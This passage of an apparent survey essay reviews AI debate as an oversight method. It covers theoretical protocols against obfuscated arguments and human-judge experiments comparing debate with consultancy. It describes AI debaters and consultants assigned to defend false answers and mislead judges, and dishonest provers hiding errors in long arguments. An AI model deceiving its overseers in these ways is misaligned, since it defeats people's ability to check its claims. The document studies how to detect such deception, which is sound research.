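The honest arguments didn't look very different from the dishonest ones. The team wrote out two of them, and each already had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete. An error in any one of many claims could have undermined the whole argument. On the final claims, the two sides differed at most by about 100% versus 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, a requirement that Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable. Whether or not Alice is honest, the judge sees a long argument in which each step seems fine when checked, and an opponent who says there must be a mistake somewhere.

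They conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if a random search would turn up a flaw whenever the conclusion was wrong. The argument must therefore be either short enough to search or robust, meaning that its conclusion could be wrong only if it contained many errors. They also believe that neither kind of argument can justify many important decisions.

### Writing the whole argument out

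Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023 as a first theoretical reply. As in the circuit example, Alice writes everything out and the judge checks only the step that Bob names. Here the steps call for human judgement, so Bob has to predict which one a person would reject. An honest debater does little more work than carrying out the argument requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Alice can't use her trick with RSA-2048, because she would have to write a line for every possible factor and would never finish.

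People often disagree about whether a step is sound, so the researchers also developed a version for uncertain judgements. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. She leaves one out and says 75% of people would find such a flaw in it. Bob disputes this, so the judge's side asks human raters whether the study has a clear flaw. Alice wins if the share who say it does is close enough to 75%.

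The guarantee for this version depends on a number K, which limits how much small changes in people's answers can affect the result. If no answer's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final result changes by less than K points. With this limit in place, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes a win more likely. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² but not with the length of the argument.

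The number of ratings can still be very large, even if it doesn't grow. With K = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because it has to estimate what share of people agree, to within a sixth of a percentage point. These constants come from a proof, and a practical version could probably use far fewer ratings.

A more basic limit is that someone has to write the argument out. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An AI system may also reach its answer through a short argument that people can't follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the version people can judge may be so much longer that the system can't produce it. If its length were the cube of the short version's, for example, a thousand steps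 would become a billion. Ideally, the debaters would split the short version into sub-claims and write out only the disputed part, but splitting lets Alice obfuscate again.

### Making Alice find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Alice split her claim but no longer require Bob to find the false part. The debate runs as follows:

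1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely he thinks a yes is.
2. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each of them.
4. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
5. They split that sub-claim in the same way, and continue until a person can judge what is left.

Alice earns points in proportion to the size of Bob's error if his probabilities are wrong in the direction she named, and she loses points if she named the wrong direction.

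Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 100 sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. In the older game, Bob had to identify the false one. In the newer game, he says that the main claim is false and that each sub-claim has a 99% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent and reflect what he knows. Alice can't earn much by disputing them, because whichever sub-claim she picks is almost certainly true, in which case Bob's probability is off by only one percentage point.

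But a dishonest Bob can give the same numbers when Alice is right. Suppose all 100 sub-claims are true, but Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true and says that exactly one is false. He is off by one percentage point on each sub-claim but completely wrong about the main claim. Alice knows this but can prove only the one-point error. The protocol can't distinguish her from a liar with an obfuscated argument, so it rejects both.

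An honest Alice therefore needs a stable decomposition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if small errors in the sub-claims grow by at most a factor of ρ. If each sub-claim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the main claim can have at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. With ρ = 4, if Bob is completely wrong about the main claim, he must be off by at least 25 percentage points on some sub-claim. Each round also counts four times as much toward the score as the one before, so Alice can make up her earlier losses by exposing this smaller error.

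Under the theorem, an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she knows the answer to every sub-claim and has a stable decomposition. If she is dishonest, some Bob can keep her reward low on average, even if her decomposition is unstable and nobody can answer its sub-claims. To show that this Bob exists, the proof adjusts his probabilities step by step until Alice can't tell them from the truth.

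Bob's computation is comparable to hers only if each round has few sub-claims, because it includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten. A suitable Bob exists, but training might not find him.

The 2025 preprint also contained an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. They and Brown-Cohen also designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems.

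### Ninety-nine papers

In Li and colleagues' new protocol, Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses at once, or pick a sub-claim at random for the next round. He doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false, so Alice gains nothing by making them hard to check.

In one example, an AI system has written a social science paper, and Alice defends one of its statistical assumptions. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the topic are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them qualify. If her main claim is false, at most 49 qualify, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about one in four, of picking a false sub-claim.

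If Alice names only 50 papers, a single error is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it may be as low as 1 in 50. He may then object that the claim is too fragile.

| Papers Alice says support the claim (of 99) | Errors needed to overturn the majority | Bob's minimum chance of picking a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 39% |
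| 99 | 50 | 51% |

To measure fragility in general, Li and colleagues use fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many questions a computer must ask to check a proof. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight. Any set of errors that would overturn the main claim must have a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that satisfies this condition. With 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, because it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority. The sensitivity is

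66 × 1/17 ≈ 3.9.

Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If the main claim is false, the false sub-claims have a total weight of at least 1 out of 3.9, so he again has at least about a one in four chance of picking a false one. The rules set a limit, ρ, on the sensitivity, and Alice loses if she exceeds it.

The weights can differ. Suppose the assumption also requires one particular dataset to be genuine. An error there alone would overturn the claim, so this sub-claim gets a weight of 1, and the sensitivity rises to 4.9. Bob should then pick the dataset about one time in five and any given paper about one time in 83. *How to Avoid Debate*, whose protocols have no opponent, assumes a similar kind of robustness, which Li and colleagues describe as the special case with equal weights.

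### Several levels of sub-claims

A judge may not be able to assess a whole paper either, so Bob's pick becomes the claim for another round. Alice might support it with sub-claims about the paper's data and methods, and Bob picks again. After d levels, the judge decides the final sub-claim. If the original claim is false, Alice loses with a probability of at least

(1/ρ)ᵈ, or ρ⁻ᵈ.

The proof works through one level at a time. If a claim is false, at least one of Alice's answers about its sub-claims must also be false, because correct answers would have given the correct result. Her false answers together are enough to overturn the claim, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning then applies to the false answer he picked.

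These chances shrink quickly, but the debaters can repeat the debate. An honest Alice never loses, at least in theory, so a single loss exposes a liar. With ρ = 4 and 99 sub-claims per split, the numbers are:

| Levels | Minimum chance of catching a liar in one run | Runs for a 95% chance | Final sub-claims in the whole argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 11 | 99 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 47 | 9,801 |
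| 3 | 1 in 64 | 191 | 970,299 |

All this assumes that the judge is never wrong about a final sub-claim. If a person judged every run and wrongly rejected 1% of true sub-claims, an honest Alice would get through all 191 runs only about 15% of the time. Allowing Alice a few losses wouldn't help much, since a liar might lose only 1.6% of the runs. Bob could perhaps reduce the problem by predicting the judge's verdicts and passing on only the sub-claims he expects the judge to reject, but the outcome would then depend heavily on his predictions.

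### Honesty against any opponent

Li and colleagues' protocol also gives a stronger kind of guarantee than prover-estimator debate. Honest play is a dominant strategy, meaning it's the best choice whatever the opponent does. Bob can work out his weights from the argument in front of him, without knowing how Alice was trained or what she will do next, and the guarantee holds for each individual question.

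Prover-estimator debate has only a Stackelberg guarantee, named after games in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. For every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who can beat her, but a different Alice may require a different Bob. A dominant strategy would work against any Alice. Without one, Bob may have to start again if training changes Alice. Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable with dominant strategies, though they report no experiments.

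The Stackelberg guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. Suppose Alice lies about ten questions in 10,000 and Bob misses all ten. His average result hardly changes, even if those ten mattered most.

### Why fragile truths lose

Li and colleagues prove that even a cleverer Bob couldn't get by with many fewer checks without knowing more about the sub-claims. Suppose Alice picks 17 of her 66 papers at random and lies about those. However Bob chooses a paper to check, the chance that she lied about it is 17 in 66, or about one in four. For any decomposition with sensitivity ρ, the errors can be placed at random so that each sub-claim has at most a 1/ρ chance of being false. Over d levels, this bound falls to ρ⁻ᵈ for each final sub-claim.

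Suppose Bob and the judge can check m final sub-claims between them, and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Then there is a false version of the argument whose acceptance rate is within m × ρ⁻ᵈ of the true version's, where d is the number of levels. To judge both versions correctly 95% of the time, they need at least 0.9 × ρᵈ checks, which is 58 for three levels with ρ = 4. Li and colleagues' protocol needs more checks than that, but the number also grows in proportion to ρᵈ, apart from a factor that depends on the desired certainty.

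The bound holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument in advance. It assumes that asking for a human judgement is the only way to learn whether a final sub-claim is true. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or some known structure in human judgement.

Without such an improvement, Alice can't defend a true claim if every argument she can find for it is fragile. For example, if exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, she loses even though she is right. Li and colleagues consider this natural, because people's judgements are imprecise and an argument that depends on every one of them deserves suspicion. Alice also needs only one robust argument, so she may be able to replace a fragile one. But when she can't, the protocol that catches liars who hide their errors well also rejects her true claim.

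The limit on sensitivity is a serious drawback for mathematical proofs. A proof of 1,000 lines usually needs every line to be correct, so its sensitivity is 1,000, and a protocol with a limit of 4 would reject it even if it were flawless. Alice could get around the limit by repeatedly splitting the proof in half, since each split has a sensitivity of only 2. But ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 pieces, and Bob would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of catching a single wrong sign, so the mathematician would do better to read all 1,000 lines.

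## Does debate help people when only the debaters can read the source?

The main experiments with human judges used much simpler debates than the protocols designed to counter obfuscated arguments. The debaters argue in ordinary prose about a short story, and the judge weighs everything they wrote instead of checking a single step. In two experiments from 2022, such arguments didn't make people more accurate. In two later ones, people were about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Most obviously, the later judges couldn't open the story, but the experiments also differed in several other ways.

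### Stories and quotations

All four experiments drew on *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of questions written by people who had read an entire text, usually a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words. Under tight time limits, people could answer only half of the questions, so skimming or searching for a keyword often isn't enough to answer them. Each question comes with four possible answers, and for a debate the experimenters kept the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues used only hard questions, which most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time.

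One question asks for the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some humans. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both sides quoted the passage in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the humans arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer added that undamaged delivery is just what bounty hunters would require. The other side pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

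A judge who can't read the story needs some assurance that the quotations are real. Khan and colleagues used a program that checks whether each quotation exactly matches text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels it verified or unverified. They told judges to trust only the verified quotations. Michael and colleagues highlighted verified quotations in yellow and listed them beside the debate in the order they appear in the story.

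Verification shows that the quoted words are in the story, but not that they support the debater's conclusion, as the alien ship illustrates. The experiments still need it because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could otherwise make up a different plot and the judge would have no way to find out.

### Arguments beside an open text

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced freelance writers to read the stories and argue for answers. Writers could write up to 500 characters for each answer and add up to three quotations. When a judge chose an answer they had defended, they earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

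The judges were 194 online workers. They could open the whole story, but only for 90 seconds, and clicking on a quotation took them to its place in the text. For some questions they saw only the story, for others they also saw both sides' quotations, and for the rest they saw the arguments as well. Each judge worked under all three conditions but never saw the same question twice.

The researchers chose wrong answers that had tempted hurried readers, careful readers or both. About half the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both groups.

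| What judges saw | Wrong answer had tempted both | Hurried readers only | Careful readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% right | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Story and quotations | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

The quotations improved accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments lowered it slightly in every column, although Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Their accuracy was no different from that of the judges who used them. But judges who reported reading the quotations did significantly better than those who didn't.

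The two arguments in this experiment didn't respond to each other, so it lacked the rebuttals that are supposed to expose lies in a debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore hired writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also chose the judges more carefully, keeping the better-performing half of 32 freelancers after a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges answered once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals. For comparison, they also judged questions with the story and the quotations but no arguments.

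| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgement, quotations only | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| First judgement, with arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Second judgement, quotations only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Second judgement, with rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that abstaining was the better choice for judges who were less than 75% sure. The share of wrong answers fell to 13–14%, with or without arguments.

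Bad writing probably isn't the explanation. When the researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals from 1 to 10, every type averaged above 7, and at least 85% of the rebuttals clearly answered the intended argument. Some of the questions may have been unsuitable. For a question about a story's mood, for example, both answers can be partly right, and neither side has a decisive fact to quote.

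### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, were 12 undergraduates from the New York University debate team, six of the researchers and a master's student. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations. A consultant got twice as much.

| | Cases | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Share of story quoted |
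|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 3.5% |
| Human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 5.8% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | |
| GPT-4 as consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | |

The study had no group that answered without help, but in 91% of the debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The researchers estimate from the debaters' ratings of the questions that even someone who knew the story would score only about 92.5%, because some answers were arguable or clearly wrong.

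The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after adjusting for differences between judges). The researchers introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, so judges had less practice with it, which may have widened the gap.

All of debate's advantage over consultancy came from cases in which the consultant lied, so debate protected judges against accepting false answers. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, and judges with consultants were right 74% of the time overall. If half of the consultants were honest, as the random assignment intended, judges were right about 88% of the time with an honest one, which is slightly better than in debates. At these rates, consultancy would match debate if consultants lied about one time in seven, and would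 beat it if they lied less often. Judges would presumably also trust consultants more if they knew that lies were rarer.

One of the published transcripts, which the researchers picked as an illustration, shows how an opponent can help. In the story, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells weapons to two Cuban agents, and the question is why. The dishonest debater said Pashkov wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, and quoted what he says during the sale: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quotation is genuine, but the honest debater quoted later scenes showing that Pashkov sold them the weapons to make them scapegoats. He takes an invoice from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car, and after their arrest the Cubans say that a "fat little Russian" framed them.

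The judge's probability for the right answer went from 50% to 30%, then to 60% and finally to 99%. It fell to 30% because the judge had overlooked the weapons in the honest debater's first quotation. When the debater complained, the judge admitted the mistake. At the end, the judge noted that the honest debater's evidence came from later in the story and that the other debater hadn't disputed it. In a consultancy on the same question, a consultant arguing for the wrong answer used the same line about a disturbance, and the judge didn't reach the right answer.

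GPT-4 was a poor debater in 2023. More than a third of the text it quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. Some judges learned to ask for a summary of the whole story, because a model defending the wrong answer might then reveal the right one. The lack of a difference between GPT-4 debate and GPT-4 consultancy may therefore only mean that GPT-4 consultants were bad at misleading judges.

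### Human judges and AI debaters

Khan and colleagues found a clear difference with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and an AI model without access to the story picked the version it rated most persuasive. The researchers kept 21 of their 30 human judges, based on how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their decisions, without looking at their accuracy. The main test had 953 judgements on 47 questions.

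People were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. The difference was significant both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could intervene (p = 0.048). For comparison, careful readers with unlimited access to the story had scored 89% on QuALITY's hard questions. The researchers expect that such readers would do better on the study's questions, because the study used only questions that all of these readers had answered correctly.

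People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%. But they answered 24 other questions, so debate's 28-point gain over this baseline is less certain than its lead over consultancy.

Before the main test, the researchers ran seven smaller experiments with different models, instructions and argument lengths. Accuracy in debates with finished transcripts was between 86% and 92% in all seven, and debate beat consultancy whenever they tested both. One of these experiments used the same version of GPT-4 as Michael and colleagues, without picking the most persuasive of several arguments, so better models can't be the only reason the two studies disagree about AI debaters. The two studies also differed in their instructions, judges and questions, and the researchers hadn't yet limited argument length in that early experiment.

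High confidence was a better sign of accuracy in the study by Khan and colleagues than in the one by Michael and colleagues. In Khan's debates with finished transcripts, verdicts given with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate. In Michael's human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

### Why judges still got it wrong

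Both teams reviewed the cases in which a judge chose the wrong answer and recorded the causes. A case could have several causes, so the columns below don't add up to 100%. The figures for Michael and colleagues cover only human debaters and consultants, and appear to come from just 24 debates and 25 consultancies.

| Cause of the mistake | Michael, debate | Michael, consultancy | Khan, debate | Khan, consultancy |
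|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest side used its evidence badly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| Judge overlooked or misread something clear | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 24% | 5% | 3% |
| Honest debater didn't answer the opponent | 21% | 0% | 26% | |
| Judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a lying consultant | | 52% | | 74% |

In most of the failed debates that Khan and colleagues examined, the honest debater never used a quotation that would have helped. Often the story contained a line that would have proved the right answer or refuted a specific lie, but the honest debater quoted something weaker or repeated an earlier quotation. In 26% of the failed debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

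In consultancy, the judge has to ask the consultant for missing evidence. If the consultant says that nothing in the story contradicts his answer, the judge cannot tell whether he is being honest or hiding something. Participants in Michael and colleagues' feedback sessions worked out ways to press a consultant, such as asking for the text around a quotation or for passages from the beginning and end of the story. They also worked out that a dishonest consultant could resist by denying that any contrary evidence existed.

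Sometimes the judge had the evidence but misread it. The judge of the Pashkov debate did this at first, but had another round to recover. In a third of the failed human debates, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after switching to the other answer, so nobody could correct the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in such cases.

Pooling the verdicts of several judges on the same question may also help. When Khan and colleagues did this, giving more weight to confident verdicts, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This means that when a judge made a mistake, most other judges typically didn't make the same one. The researchers don't know whether pooling mainly made up for lapses by judges or for weak arguments by honest debaters.

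The researchers assigned these causes themselves, with the full story and the right answer at hand. Better quotations are easy to find under those conditions, so the share of mistakes blamed on honest debaters may be too high. Both teams hope that more skilled debaters will remove such mistakes, but a more skilled dishonest debater might cause others.

### What changed after 2022

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
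|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, 90 seconds | All of it, 5 minutes | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly student debaters | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Rounds | 1 | 2 | Judge decides, 2.7 on average | 3 |
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | 19 participants, told the answer after each case | 21 trained and selected workers |
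| Comparison | Same quotations without arguments | Same quotations without arguments | Consultancy | Consultancy |
| Effect of debate | No clear effect | No significant effect | +10 points | +10 points |

Michael and colleagues suspect that judges who can skim the story pay little attention to the arguments. This is plausible, but none of the four experiments tested it by showing the same debates to people with and without the story.

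Only the two-turn experiment isolated the effect of an extra round on human judges, and the single rebuttal it added made no difference. Longer debates might still help. Michael and colleagues argue that debaters lie less if the opponent can always reply once more, and the writers in 2022 never had to defend their rebuttals. Longer debates haven't helped AI judges. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports equal accuracy for one and two.

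Khan and colleagues also had people judge debates between weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Accuracy was lower than in any of their experiments with GPT-4, which suggests that skilled debaters help, although the weaker models debated different questions. Michael and colleagues found a six-point difference in judges' accuracy between human and GPT-4 debates, but it wasn't statistically significant.

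In a pilot for the single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues tried time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and accuracy hardly changed. Judges who saw the arguments took a median of 57 seconds anyway. All three limits are much too short to read the story, so the pilot doesn't show what people would do with an hour.

None of the experiments compared trained judges with untrained ones. In the single-turn experiment, judges improved by about four points with practice, but they improved as much without arguments as with them, so more practice on that task probably wouldn't have made the arguments useful.

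The comparison also changed. The 2022 work tested whether arguments help someone who already has the quotations. The later experiments compared debate with a consultant who lied half of the time and chose the quotations. Even if arguments were useless in both settings, debate would still do better than the consultant as long as the opposing debater supplied quotations that a dishonest consultant would have left out.

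### Is it only a way to find quotations?

One could object that debate produced the positive results only by retrieving evidence for the judge. If so, a good search tool might have done as well, and we would learn little from the experiments about whether debate helps people check reasoning.

The 2022 results support this objection. Quotations made people more accurate, and adding arguments did not improve accuracy further. Khan and colleagues made a similar comparison with the story hidden, but with an AI model as the judge. The AI judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. The arguments seem to have helped the dishonest side more. There is no matching test with people, but 81% of the 16 human judges who filled in a questionnaire said they relied mostly on quotations.

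Debate probably helped because of which passages the judge saw. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and still leave out the scene with the invoice, but an opponent in a debate will quote it. The data don't fit the simpler objection that debate works by showing the judge more of the story. Human consultants quoted about 1,600 characters on average and human debaters only about 970, yet people judged the debates more accurately. Khan and colleagues capped debates and consultancies at the same total number of words, and judges were still more accurate with debate.

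An opponent may also help without quoting anything. Michael and colleagues think consultants had to quote so much because nobody could vouch for their claims, while a debater's claim becomes more credible if the opponent can't refute it. The judge in the Pashkov debate reasoned partly this way. The same reasoning would help with the bounty hunters, since a judge who can't search the story can still notice that nobody has quoted a line mentioning them. But the researchers didn't test this explanation separately from the effect of the quotations.

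When the judge has the text in front of her, quotations help by showing her where to look. In the single-turn experiment, everything quoted was already in the story on the judge's screen, so the quotations only saved her from searching 5,000 words in 90 seconds. That alone improved results by 4 to 10 points. The mathematician with a long manuscript is in a similar position, because the wrong sign is on one of the pages she already has. But a line of a proof may still need explaining once she finds it, whereas a reader usually understands a line of a story immediately.

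The number of quotations alone can also push people towards an answer. Parrish and colleagues report that judges who saw arguments became about four points more likely to choose an answer for each additional quotation supporting it. A dishonest debater could exploit this by adding genuine quotations that prove nothing.

One could test whether the arguments themselves help people by hiding the story from two groups of judges, then showing one group complete debates and the other only the quotations from those debates. In later work on QuALITY, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used AI judges rather than people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews the field, including the human experiments described here, and calls for more work with people. Irving and Amanda Askell suggested in 2019 that debate helps only judges above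 some minimum level of ability, and the review considers it an open question whether people are above that level.

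## Does debate help people when no document is withheld from them?

When the debaters can read a story that the judge can't, almost any relevant quotation will help the judge. A harder test gives everyone the same material, so debaters can help only by knowing more or reasoning better. Kenton and colleagues made the first broad comparison of the two situations in 2024. All their judges were AI models, so the results aren't direct evidence about people.

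The study used nine sets of questions with two possible answers each. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The ninth set included images. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, argued both sides, and four models served as judges.

| Judge (an AI model) | Debate against a direct answer, article hidden | Debate against a direct answer, nothing hidden |
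|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

On the questions with an article, judges did best when they read it without a debate. When judges can see everything, debaters can add only knowledge or reasoning that the judges lack. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro could add little when the judge was also Gemini 1.5 Pro, and one of the copies was arguing for the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that training has prepared models to answer questions rather than to judge debates. People may not have that handicap, which is one reason to repeat the test with them.

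Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets, but the consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time. When the AI system could instead choose which answer to argue for, it chose correctly on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden. The judges tended to agree with a lone consultant whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they rejected wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more of the right ones. On these questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with debate and with consultancy, and the weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

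### Claims about COVID-19

Two later studies used human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people whether 121 claims about COVID-19 were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles.

The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating, could question the AI speakers over three rounds, and then answered again. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the debaters and the consultant.

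| Judges | Protocol | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | Debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were right 10 percentage points more often after debate than after consultancy (p < 0.01). The difference was 15 points for mainstream judges and about 5 for sceptics, though the difference for sceptics wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.2). Before any discussion, sceptics were almost as accurate as everyone else. Many of the claims were probably too specific to judge from a general view of the pandemic, such as the claim that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure.

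The published percentages also show how many judges changed their minds in each direction.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, right afterwards | 74 of 165 (45%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Right at first, wrong afterwards | 43 of 283 (15%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

Judges who started with a wrong answer corrected it equally often under both protocols. Debate's 10-point advantage came entirely from fewer judges giving up a right answer, which is a useful but narrow benefit.

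As in the story experiments with human consultants, the losses came from consultants who argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer and 37% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong one, compared with 70% in debate. At these rates, consultancy would match debate if the consultant were wrong about 30% of the time, and beat it if the consultant were wrong less often.

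The same breakdown explains why debate seemed to help sceptics less. When the consultant defended the wrong answer, sceptics were right in 47% of sessions and mainstream judges in 29%. The sceptics were harder to mislead, so an opponent had fewer errors to prevent. After debate, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

The debates and consultancies didn't use the same group of judges, though, which weakens the comparison. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first, with all 68 judges, then picked 51 of them for the debates because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges had also had practice, since the 68 had completed an average of 6.6 consultancies each. Their accuracy before the debates was only two points higher, so they didn't know much more about the claims. But careful people may be better at resisting a bad argument, which could account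 for some of the 10 points. The 448 debate sessions also came from just 51 people, so they are weaker evidence than sessions with 448 separate judges would be.

Debate also made the judges' probability estimates slightly more accurate. Their Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Someone who always reported 50% would score 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after a debate and considerably worse after a consultancy.

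### Ten unfamiliar technologies

Unlike Rahman and colleagues, who chose a subject on which people have strong opinions, Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which most people have weak ones. Their study, which the machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted this year, reports results from 507 online participants, who each saw one debate or consultancy. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, played both debaters and the consultant. Debates had three rounds, with at most 100 words per speech.

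One question concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned them, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the country funded exploratory research and gave up when commercial flights looked unviable. In the debate, the honest side points out that the Concorde entered service in 1976 and that the ban kept it off routes across America. Its opponent replies, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

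The debater made this bad argument because the rules required each side to keep to its general view of the topic, which here meant arguing as if nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. A debater free to choose could have admitted that the Concorde flew and disputed only the ban. A judge who remembers the Concorde but knows nothing about aviation law would have found that argument much harder to see through.

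| What people did | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a different question on the topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then talked to other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% after the debate, 62.2% after the talk |
| Read a debate, then talked to two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% after the debate, 57.1% after the talk |

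These group sizes, from the paper's appendix, add up to 493, which is 14 fewer than the stated total. Only the simple debate produced a significant gain after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.028).

Of the 92 people who read a simple debate, 19 switched to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one. Consultancy made people change their minds more often, but in no particular direction, with 16 of the 80 switching to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 for debate, so they would probably have said that the consultant helped them.

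### How much of the gain is real?

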